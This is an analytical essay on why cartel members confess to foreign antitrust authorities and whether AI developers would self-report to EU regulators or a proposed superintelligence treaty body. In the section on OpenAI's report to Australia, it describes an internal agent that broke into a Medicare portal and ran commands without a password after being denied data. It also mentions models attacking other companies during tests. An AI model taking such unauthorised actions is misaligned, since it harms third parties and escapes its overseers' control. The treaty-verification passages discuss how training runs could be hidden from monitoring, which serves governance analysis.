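A lasting American retreat could give firms less reason to confess. Suppose a firm has cartel profits in both markets and faces the American penalties from the first example and the European penalties from the Commission-only example. With both authorities active, it has reason to confess once the risk of exposure passes 34 percent. Without an American fine or prison term, the threshold rises to 55 percent, even if American customers can still claim triple damages.

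Foreign cartels would be less likely to be exposed if American investigators stopped looking for them. The European Commission could have fewer cases, because firms such as Rhône-Poulenc approached it only after an American investigation had begun. Larger European fines could replace much of the financial threat of American prosecution, but not the threat of prison.

Applications outside the United States peaked in 2023, a year after American fines had fallen to $2 million. This suggests that other programs can attract firms when American enforcement looks weak, but one year is limited evidence, and many of the applicants may have been in purely domestic cartels. Foreign firms also cannot assume that the decline in American enforcement will last. Early in 2026, American investigators searched semiconductor companies suspected of price-fixing, according to A&O Shearman.

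## How firms found their cartels and why they reported abroad

A firm can confess to a cartel only once someone with the authority to confess knows about it. In a small firm, that person is often running the cartel, while in a multinational, sales managers may hide it from head office for years. Jaspers (2019), in *Leniency in exchange for cartel confessions*, found from interviews in the Netherlands that this difference also affects the decision to confess. An owner who confesses admits his own misconduct, while the chief executive of a multinational may only be reporting what managers at a distant subsidiary did.

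### How head office finds out

Mergers often lead firms to discover and report cartels. Lawyers look for hidden liabilities before a sale, and the seller would rather deal with them before the buyer finds them. One lawyer told Jaspers that leniency was a way to get rid of "some skeletons in the closet". New managers may also want a fresh start, and they become responsible for any collusion they allow to continue.

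Compliance audits can expose a cartel without an acquisition. Bergman and Sokol's *The Air Cargo Cartel* uses that case to show how a compliance program can help a firm take advantage of leniency. This suggests that an internal check may have led to Lufthansa's confession, though the takeover of Swiss could have prompted the check.

Employees sometimes report a cartel to their employer, but many don't trust internal reporting. *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025) cites an EY survey in which more than half of employees doubted that their company would act on an internal report, and nearly half feared retaliation.

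A subpoena or raid prompts the lawyers for every cartel member to start investigating at the same time. An inquiry into another product can have a similar effect. Hammond said in 2001 that more than 30 grand juries were investigating suspected international cartels, and that over half of those investigations had begun with leads from a separate market. The lysine case led investigators to citric acid, and then to three other food additives and chemicals: sodium gluconate, sodium erythorbate and maltol.

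Hammond said the same had happened in the vitamin cartels. Prosecutors investigating vitamins B3 and B4 had found leads about vitamins A, C and E, and he said these leads prompted Rhône-Poulenc to seek immunity. He was better placed to know what investigators had found than why the company confessed. His account is consistent with the unnamed lawyers' claim about the Hoechst merger.

Some firms confess because of a commercial grievance. In two of the cases Jaspers studied, a cartel member used leniency against a dominant firm that supplied and competed with it. One executive said the dominant firm had made business harder for him every year.

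### From suspicion to filing

The first task is to stop anyone destroying evidence. Krotoski and Sidhu advise companies to send staff a notice immediately telling them to keep their files, and then to search selected documents and emails. One of Micron's sales managers altered his notes after the company received its subpoena, which shows that telling staff about an investigation isn't enough to protect the evidence.

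A firm doesn't need all the facts before it asks for a marker. Hammond said that the Antitrust Division might give a firm several weeks if the Division had no open investigation, but might give it only a few days, or refuse a marker, if an investigation was already open. If the firm then found that the cartel covered more products or countries, the Division would extend the immunity, provided that the firm was cooperating and met the usual conditions. Much of the internal investigation can therefore take place after the firm approaches the authorities.

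Interviewing staff is harder because the firm's lawyers represent the firm rather than its employees. A sales manager who describes a cartel meeting may help his employer win immunity while incriminating himself, particularly under Type B, which doesn't guarantee protection for individuals. He needs his own lawyer, who may advise him to say nothing until prosecutors promise not to charge him, but the firm needs his evidence. Stephan and Nikpay (2014), in *Leniency Theory and Complex Realities*, count securing employees' cooperation among the main difficulties of coming forward.

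A firm may also have too little evidence to apply for leniency. A company lawyer told Jaspers that an internal investigation had mapped regional agreements with competitors in detail. The company drafted a leniency application but never filed it, because it had little in writing beyond suspicions.

Meanwhile the firm has to judge whether a cartel partner will confess first. Asking is risky because the question might prompt the partner to go to the authorities, so the firm has to rely on signs such as a partner's pending merger, a missed meeting or a commercial dispute. Some firms want to do the right thing, but others resist confessing at this stage. According to *Strategic Considerations in Deciding to Seek Leniency*, a guide for lawyers, reluctant firms may instinctively want to fight the government, and it can take an extensive internal investigation to convince them that the conduct was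 serious.

The board must then choose which authorities to tell. In Winston & Strawn's *Paul Victor's Take on Leniency Through the Ages*, the antitrust lawyer Paul Victor recalls cases in which his firm sought first place for a client in seven or eight jurisdictions, often with incomplete information. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brent Snyder Delivers Remarks*, Snyder says he took notice when Gary Spratling, who oversaw the adoption of the American leniency policy, raised the concern that the cost of filing so widely could deter some firms from confessing at all. If filing everywhere added $20 million to the cost of confessing, the threshold in the first worked example would rise from 28 to 33 percent.

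Once a firm has decided to confess to one major authority, applying to another usually costs little compared with the fine it risks by not applying. If an application costs $2 million and the firm sees a 50 percent chance that the authority will otherwise fine it, applying makes sense when the fine would be more than $4 million. The same calculation applies to the firm's home state, so a company that sells mostly abroad may have more reason to hurry to Washington or Brussels than to its own government.

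### Why some firms stay silent

Researchers who study leniency through official decisions mainly see the cartels that authorities caught. Interviews can also reach people who kept quiet. In 2012, Sokol surveyed and interviewed American antitrust practitioners. According to Jaspers, Sokol was the first to test in this way how leniency decisions work in practice, but he didn't interview cartel members. Sokol pointed out that firms and their employees have different incentives, and that employees who break the rules are hard to control.

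Stephan, an academic, and Nikpay, a practising lawyer, also doubt that a firm decides as a single rational actor, and they say firms find penalties hard to estimate. The formula used here can therefore show which way a change in the law pushes a firm, but a real board would know its own threshold only roughly.

Jaspers interviewed 17 competition lawyers, six company lawyers and 11 executives or directors with experience of cartels. Seven of the 11 had decided not to seek leniency. Of the four who did, two wanted to change how they did business and two wanted to hurt their partners.

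The people Jaspers interviewed gave several reasons for staying silent:

- They had too little evidence for an application.
- They feared how others in their industry would react. One company lawyer said that competitors who were also partners in legitimate projects would treat the firm "like dirt".
- They considered it wrong to betray colleagues, even if confessing would save money.
- Preparing an application would cost money and management time immediately, while a fine was uncertain and years away.
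- Customers could sue.

Some interviewees said damages could reach four or five times the fine. If damages were four times the fine, the threshold in the Commission-only example would rise from 44 to 86 percent, and few firms would confess unless they thought they were almost certain to be caught.

The interviews produced no evidence of some of the more elaborate schemes economists have imagined, such as reporting a small cartel to distract officials from a larger one. But lawyers described clients overstating their offences to secure leniency, and applications in the same case sometimes contradicted one another.

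The sample is a weak guide to worldwide cartels. Jaspers found the executives through their lawyers, and 30 to 40 percent of the people approached refused to take part. Among cartel members, multinationals were the most likely to refuse. The cartels had three to seven members and lasted 3.4 years on average. Loyalty could be stronger among Dutch building firms, which may meet again on the next project, than among airlines on different continents. Most of the executives probably also faced little risk of prison in the United States.

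### How many confessions are spontaneous?

Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Delays in Leniency Application*, used European Commission decisions from October 1996 to March 2012 to test whether leniency is a race to confess, as antitrust officials often describe it. In 78 of the 96 cartels in their main sample, at least one firm applied for leniency. More than three-quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had collapsed, and nearly 40 percent came at least a year after the collapse. More than half came after the Commission had raided the members.

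These figures probably make firms look slower than they are now. The sample includes investigations that began before the Commission introduced leniency in July 1996, so nobody could have applied before those investigations started. The Commission also didn't promise full immunity until 2002. The average delay was 20 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones.

*Risks to the continued success of leniency* (Polley, 2017) reproduces a count by the legal scholar Wils that shows how much had changed. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

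| Period | Commission cartel decisions with fines | Decisions in which a firm received immunity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2001–2005 | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| 2006–2010 | 31 | 25 | 81% |
| 2011–2015 | 23 | 21 | 91% |

A firm can receive immunity after an investigation has begun, so the table doesn't prove that these confessions started the cases. But Lapenta reported that nearly all the cases the Commission decided in 2006–17 began with an immunity applicant. He also cites a 2017 OECD survey in which leniency led to the detection of 80 percent of cartel cases in the EU and about half in Canada, Germany, South Korea and New Zealand.

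A firm that applies for leniency in Brussels before any European investigation begins may still be reacting to an American one, as Rhône-Poulenc and Micron were. European data therefore understate how often an investigation somewhere preceded the application.

An authority can also get most of its cases from leniency even if most cartel members never confess. If it finds two cartels by itself and learns of 20 from immunity applicants, leniency accounts for 91 percent of its cases, however many other cartels stay hidden. Stephan and Nikpay concluded that the EU relied too heavily on leniency and that its own investigations posed only a weak threat.

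They also suspected that most firms report cartels that have already ended or that the authorities are very likely to discover. Their study of 40 international cartels found, according to Jaspers, that 53 percent had ended before anyone applied for leniency and 6 percent ended afterwards. Confessing is more attractive once a cartel has ended, as it was in the DRAM and car parts cases.

Lufthansa is the clearest exception among the five firms. Sumitomo may be another, although a suspicious carmaker may have alarmed it.

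### Paying employees to report

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division began offering rewards to people who report antitrust crimes. It runs the program with the US Postal Service, which can already pay for information about violations of postal laws, so Congress didn't need to pass a new law. Relying on postal law may limit the program's use against foreign cartels with no connection to the American mail.

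Krotoski and Sidhu explain that the information must be original, be given voluntarily, and lead to penalties of at least $1 million. The reward is 15 to 30 percent of the money collected. A person who took part in the cartel can qualify unless he coerced others or was clearly its leader or originator. He can at first stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer.

On a $200 million fine, the reward would be between $30 million and $60 million. Stanley Adams, who gave the European Commission evidence against Roche in 1973, asked for no payment and went to jail. A manager in a similar position today might receive millions of dollars from the United States, but the reward wouldn't protect him from prosecution at home.

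The first award, in January 2026, was $1 million. Awards are 15 to 30 percent of the penalty, which implies a penalty of between about $3.3 million and $6.7 million, far smaller than the fines in the five cartels. The award shows that the Division will pay, but not that the program can expose a worldwide cartel.

In theory, rewards should make firms confess sooner. Suppose ten employees know about a cartel and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is 18 percent. If the authorities also have a 15 percent chance of finding the cartel on their own, the total risk is about 31 percent. This is just above the 28 percent threshold in the first example, so the firm should confess even if it trusts its partners completely.

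A tip can also make the firm ineligible for Type A leniency. It can then get Type B at best, which does not automatically protect its staff. A company that hears an internal complaint about price-fixing therefore has good reason to seek a marker at once.

But rewards may also stop companies from hearing such complaints. If an employee warns his employer, the company may rush to claim immunity, leaving him with no share of a fine on it and perhaps no reward at all. If he goes straight to prosecutors, head office may not learn of the cartel until it receives a subpoena. Rewards would then expose the cartel without making the company confess any sooner.

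The Justice Department's Criminal Division has tried to reduce this conflict in its own whistleblower program. A firm that reports within 120 days of an internal complaint can qualify for a presumption that it won't be charged, even if the employee went to prosecutors first. In cartel cases, immunity still goes only to the earliest qualifying applicant.

There is little evidence yet on how companies have responded. The Criminal Division's program attracted more than 250 tips in its first few months, but tips from individuals don't show whether companies are confessing. Krotoski, a former antitrust prosecutor, and Sidhu expect a tighter race to report. They advise companies on compliance, so they have an interest in clients taking the threat seriously.

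### The five confessions compared

The table brings together the firms that won immunity in the five cartels. Several of the triggers are inferences from dates.

| Cartel | Firm and home state | Trigger | Authorities told | Penalties avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | Rhône-Poulenc, France | American inquiry into other vitamins (official account); pending merger (unnamed lawyers) | US, European Commission | About $90–100 million in the US, plus EU fines for vitamins A and E |
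| DRAM | Micron, United States | Subpoena (inferred) | US, European Commission | US and EU fines; the four convicted in the US paid $84–300 million there |
| Air cargo | Lufthansa, Germany | Compliance check or takeover of Swiss (both inferred) | US, European Commission, Switzerland | About $430 million in the US and at least €210 million in the EU |
| LCD panels | Samsung, South Korea | DRAM case (inferred) | US, European Commission, South Korea | About $590 million in the US, plus EU and Korean fines |
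| Wire harnesses | Sumitomo, Japan | Unknown; possibly a carmaker's complaint | European Commission; probably Canada and the US | €291.6 million in the EU, plus any US fine |

The estimate for Rhône-Poulenc is based on the American fines on Roche and BASF, scaled by each firm's share of the world market around 1990. The American figures for Lufthansa and Samsung are similarly based on their cartel partners' fines. Only Sumitomo's figure comes from an official calculation.

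Direct testimony about motive exists only for Rhône-Poulenc, from Hammond and the unnamed lawyers. The other four firms' motives have to be inferred from what each stood to lose and when it confessed.

The best-supported motive for reporting abroad is fear of large fines in the United States and Europe. All five firms won immunity from the European Commission, which cannot imprison anyone. Sumitomo avoided an EU fine about ten times as large as the one it paid in Japan. Few firms had come forward under the first American program, when fines were small. The firms' sales in the two markets explain why they went abroad, because each authority bases its fines largely on sales in its own territory. The firms didn't necessarily prefer foreign governments to their own. Samsung, for example, also confessed in South Korea.

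The next motive is fear that a partner would talk. LG reported the panel cartel within months of Samsung, and Furukawa sought leniency over wire harnesses before the raids. Samsung and Sumitomo therefore had good reason to worry, though no document shows that they knew their partners' plans. Rhône-Poulenc and Micron could also expect an investigation to make their partners nervous.

The evidence that pending deals led firms to report is more direct, but it covers fewer firms. The lawyers' claim about Rhône-Poulenc fits the dates and the Dutch interviews. Lufthansa's takeover of Swiss could have revealed the cartel, but it did not give Lufthansa a merger review to protect. Micron's attempt to buy Hynix had collapsed before the subpoena arrived.

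The evidence that fear of prison led firms to report is weaker. Rhône-Poulenc confessed before any foreigner had served time in the United States for an international cartel. Samsung's executives had more reason to fear prison in 2006, after American prosecutors had begun jailing DRAM executives, but the company's fine alone could explain its decision to report.

The risk of damages claims gave all five firms a reason to stay silent, and the Dutch interviews contain better evidence of this than of any motive for confessing. Within two days of the air cargo raids, customers had filed 20 class actions against Lufthansa in the United States. Jaspers, citing Bergman and Sokol, estimates that Lufthansa spent an average of $12 million a year on outside lawyers between 2005 and 2009, or about $60 million in total. If its defence would have cost the same without leniency, including this spending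 raises the earlier estimate of its threshold for confessing from 11–26 percent to 17–31 percent. Lufthansa could therefore expect to gain from confessing if it saw even a one-in-three chance that somebody would expose the cartel.

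## What foreign and international authorities can do to AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The firms in the five cartels confessed to authorities that could fine them heavily. No international body has that kind of power over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission, which can fine these developers under the EU's AI Act even if they are based elsewhere. Other governments can use their criminal law or chip export controls, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would go much further.

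### Fines and market access in Europe

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the main duties. All providers must keep technical documentation, explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Models released before August 2025 have a transition period.

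The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For a cartel member of the same size, the limit would be €2 billion.

The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A restriction could cost more than a fine. If the same developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it would lose about €670 million in sales during two months without access to that market.

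EU cartel law reaches some conduct abroad, but the AI Act's rules for providers cover models placed on the EU market. The Commission may therefore be unable to act against a developer that takes dangerous risks with a model in its own laboratory, unless the developer offers that model in the EU.

Fines can reach 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for AI practices that the act bans. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The bans apply to particular harmful uses rather than to the training of powerful models.

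### The Commission's first questions

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, used its new powers within a month by sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

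Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead reports that the 30 or more companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but cash.ch names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

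A request for information includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate, so a firm with something to hide takes a risk if it lies. A request is not a finding that the firm has broken the law.

The AI Act has no leniency program for model providers like the one the Commission has long run for cartels. When the Commission sets a provider's fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the firm has made. The act does not list self-reporting among these factors, although it does for fines involving other AI systems. Officials could still treat a firm that confessed more leniently, but the firm could not count on it.

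By early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine on a model provider under these rules. Developers knew the maximum penalty but had no past cases to help them estimate a likely one.

### OpenAI's report to Australia

The American company OpenAI has reported its own model's misconduct to a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026.

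Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

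OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company had begun reviewing past agent activity after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the team found the breach during that review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Car parts suppliers had found some of their other cartels in much the same way.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after its security team recorded it. OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

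It sent the report to an email address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear until 19 September, so the government caused some of the delay. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without the government's agreement.

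OpenAI seems to have had no specific legal duty to tell the Australian government about the breach. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and officials told the responsible minister in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents immediately, but it is unclear whether that duty covers an internal model that breaks into a website outside Europe.

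The government announced the breach in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was adequate. Ministers called the damage minor, but the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

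OpenAI's email partly resembled a cartel confession because it gave a foreign government evidence of a possible crime that the government had apparently not noticed in nearly three months. But OpenAI described the incident as a "security vulnerability", wrote to the victim rather than to a prosecutor and asked for nothing in return. The known consequences by late November were a public rebuke, an investigation and political support for stricter rules. A quicker report to a senior official might have softened the rebuke, but Australia had no policy promising developers better treatment for reporting that way.

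### Credit for reporting illegal chip sales

American export controls reward firms, including foreign ones, for reporting their own violations. The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and its rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The department's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting point for a fine if a firm reports a breach before officials learn of it elsewhere. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sale. In a serious case involving $100 million of chips, reporting could cut the starting point from $200 million to $100 million. Since 2023 the department has also treated deliberately hiding a significant breach as grounds for a heavier penalty. A firm that reports someone else's breach can earn credit towards any later case against it, much as Amnesty Plus rewards a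 firm for reporting a second cartel.

The credit reduces a firm's penalty but doesn't give it immunity, and it isn't reserved for the first firm to report. This removes some of the pressure to report before a partner does. A firm can still lose the credit if its partner reports first, because officials will already know about the conduct.

In October 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC told the US Commerce Department that one of its chips had turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company it was not allowed to supply. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had found the chip by taking the processor apart. TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had apparently ordered it. Like several of the cartel members, TSMC went to a foreign government when exposure was already likely, but it reported suspected evasion by others and did not confess to deliberate wrongdoing. Reuters reported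 in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but no penalty has been confirmed.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, make a detailed proposal for an international AI body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, and their draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

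The draft treaty limits the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach each limit. The third figure is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report and approval by inspectors | 7.3 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 2 years |
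| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | About 73 days |

These limits would stop much of what leading developers already do. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum computation to train its V3 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, continuously monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that would make superintelligence easier to build.

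An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run the agreement. It would oversee a technical body that tracks chips, reviews training plans and can order developers to pause a worrying training run. Inspectors from both countries would have to attend and approve each run above the lower limit. The technical body could therefore stop a developer's work directly, which no international organisation can do today.

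Under the international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, each state would set up its own agency to punish firms and researchers for banned research, with penalties severe enough to deter them. The international body could not fine developers itself. Scher and colleagues leave the amounts to national law but note that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided for fines and imprisonment. American and Chinese developers would thus face penalties under their own countries' laws.

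The Council's own penalties apply to states. It could demand closer monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows states, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. These can target private projects as well as governments. A developer could lose its business as a result, but the aim would be to stop the danger, rather than to impose a punishment set by a court.

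Any state could request an inspection of a suspected site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

But the Council would have to approve an inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them investigate with their own intelligence services. Even so, a developer with its government's support would have less to fear from inspectors than one acting alone.

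### Protection for people but not for firms

The draft treaty does much more for individuals who report violations. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who provide credible information in good faith. States could not prosecute, dismiss or threaten them in retaliation, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting. They could report anonymously, and states would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage.

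Stanley Adams, the Roche informant, would have had a much stronger claim to protection under such terms. However, the draft does not specify whether an engineer who took part in the violation would escape punishment, and it sets no reward. Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers but warn that states may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

The draft requires a government that learns of an illegal training run to stop it and report it to the technical body. Each state must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries in banned areas of research. A firm could use this channel to report itself, but none of the draft's 15 articles offers a lighter penalty to a firm that confesses.

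### How an international body could detect violations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking large AI projects, any of which could raise a developer's risk of exposure. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

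The technical methods still need substantial research, and developers could probably get around them until that research is done. Whistleblower programs could start much sooner, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting, a secret has a 6 percent chance of coming out when three people know it and an 87 percent chance when 100 do. A large training run would therefore be much harder to hide than a few researchers working on a new method.

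Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, and add that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Neither study tested these methods on a real violation, so the disagreement rests on judgment.

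Both studies focus on states that try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside their study and assume that governments will be closely involved in the largest AI projects. A cartel member in Osaka or Paris could usually confess abroad without accusing its own government of anything, but a developer in such a project might be reporting its government's violation along with its own.

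## Whether AI developers would confess to an international body

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests applying leniency to AI systems themselves, so that when they collude with one another, the first to report the others escapes punishment. One of its precedents is the EU trucks cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first. The paper doesn't address whether the companies that build AI systems would confess, and no published study appears to answer that question. The comparison here is therefore original analysis except where it cites a source.

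If states adopted a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and a developer secretly broke the treaty's limits on training, whether the developer would confess in exchange for leniency would depend on seven conditions. The cartels met these conditions to different degrees.

### A partner who could confess first

A cartel needs at least two firms, so each member risked being reported by another. LG went to the American authorities within months of Samsung. An AI developer can exceed a training limit without a rival's help, and rivals that keep to the limit fall behind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) similarly argues that if developers agreed among themselves to pause, each would have a huge incentive to break the agreement and gain market power.

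The developer may still depend on suppliers who know what it is doing, such as a cloud company that rents it chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. A cloud provider with that duty would be in much the same position as a cartel partner. If three suppliers knew of the breach and each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one did.

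A developer that owns its chips and keeps the work within a small team has no such partner. In the earlier two-firm example, this leaves only the 15 percent chance that the authorities find the breach themselves. Immunity for the first firm to confess also puts no pressure on the developer, because no other firm can confess before it does. Only its own employees could report the breach first. The developer could wait until inspectors arrived and confess then. An international body would therefore need a deadline, perhaps like the American rule that a firm must report promptly after discovering its offence.

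### A real chance of exposure

Investigators were already looking at vitamins when Rhône-Poulenc confessed, and probably at memory chips when Micron did. An AI developer's chance of exposure depends heavily on the size of its breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

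These estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting one under the sea or in a mine.

The draft treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100s, about a 600th of the size that satellites can reliably detect. At the efficiency the draft assumes, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would reach the banned amount of training in about 12 days.

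Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Sales records can also show who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further work would leave around a million untraced.

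The developer may also expose itself by trying to profit from the breach. A cartel's price looks like any other, but a model much more capable than permitted training should produce would attract attention. Scher proposes testing models for such unexplained improvements, though he warns that a result could only justify further investigation. A developer that used the model only privately, for instance to speed up its own research, would avoid this risk.

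### A penalty larger than the gain

In the first worked example, exposure cost a cartel member far more than silence was worth. The balance could be very different in AI. Suppose, in invented figures in millions of dollars, that a secretly trained model is worth 2,000 to its developer and the fine is 300. That is 3 percent of a turnover of 10,000, the most that the AI Act would allow. With damages and the executives' fear of prison set at zero, silence pays if

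2,000 > 300p.

A developer would be better off staying silent however likely exposure is. Even if exposure were certain (p = 1), silence would leave it 1,700 better off. As the table shows, confessing is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds G/p.

| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed if G is 500 | If G is 2,000 | If G is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 1,700 | 6,700 | 67,000 |
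| 60% | 800 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

The formula assumes that an exposed firm keeps its gain. If the authorities also confiscate the model and everything the firm earned from it, silence is worth (1 − p)G − pF. At a 30 percent risk, the penalty needed on top of confiscation falls to about 4,700.

A fine of 6,700 would be two-thirds of this developer's yearly turnover, but losing its markets could cost as much. If the United States and the EU together provided 70 percent of its sales, a year's exclusion from both would cost it 7,000 in sales. If the EU alone excluded it and provided a fifth of its sales, it would take more than three years to lose that much. Its profit would fall by less than its sales because it would save some costs, although customers who left might not return.

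Enforcers could make a similar threat using chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that they could revoke the digital licences that let chips run, make chips shut themselves down or restrict trade with an offender. If these measures halved the developer's sales, the loss would pass 6,700 after about 16 months. Few companies would have to cooperate, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The special memory the chips need comes from three firms, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, all of which took part in the DRAM cartel.

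Immunity must require the developer to give up what it gained by breaking the rules. If it could confess and keep the model, confessing would always be better for it than staying silent, but breaking the rules would also always be better than following them. A developer could train an illegal model, report it and go on selling it. Letting it keep even a quarter of the gain would guarantee it a profit of 500 from breaking the rules and confessing.

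An AI developer would find it harder to surrender what it gained than a price-fixer, which can stop and compensate its customers. Even if the developer deleted a model, its researchers would still know how they made it, and Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. The international body might therefore have to bar the firm from related work for several years, which would make confessing less attractive.

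A large penalty also does not produce confessions by itself. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend penalties high enough to offset the expected gain from breaking the law. Leaving aside damages and prison, the same penalty is needed to make confession worthwhile, so a firm that faced it from the start would obey the rules. Confession becomes attractive only if something changes after the breach. For example, a developer facing a penalty of 6,700 might see a 10 percent risk of exposure. It expects to lose 670 and goes ahead. If a senior researcher then leaves in anger and the risk rises to 35 percent, the expected loss rises to about 2,300, and the developer should confess. Rhône-Poulenc's risk of exposure had risen in much the same way by the time it confessed.

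### Reach abroad and personal risk

The American and European authorities could reach foreign cartel members through their own markets. An international body would have no market of its own, so it would have to rely on states that control a large market or the supply of chips. A developer that sells widely in Europe and uses chips made by TSMC is about as exposed as the Japanese car parts makers were. One that sells mainly at home and uses domestic chips has much less to lose.

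Cartel executives faced prison in the United States, but fines explain the early confessions better. Scher thinks the penalties for banned AI research could plausibly include prison too. In the formula, at a 30 percent risk, the penalty on the firm would have to exceed about 5,700 even if executives valued staying out of prison at 1,000.

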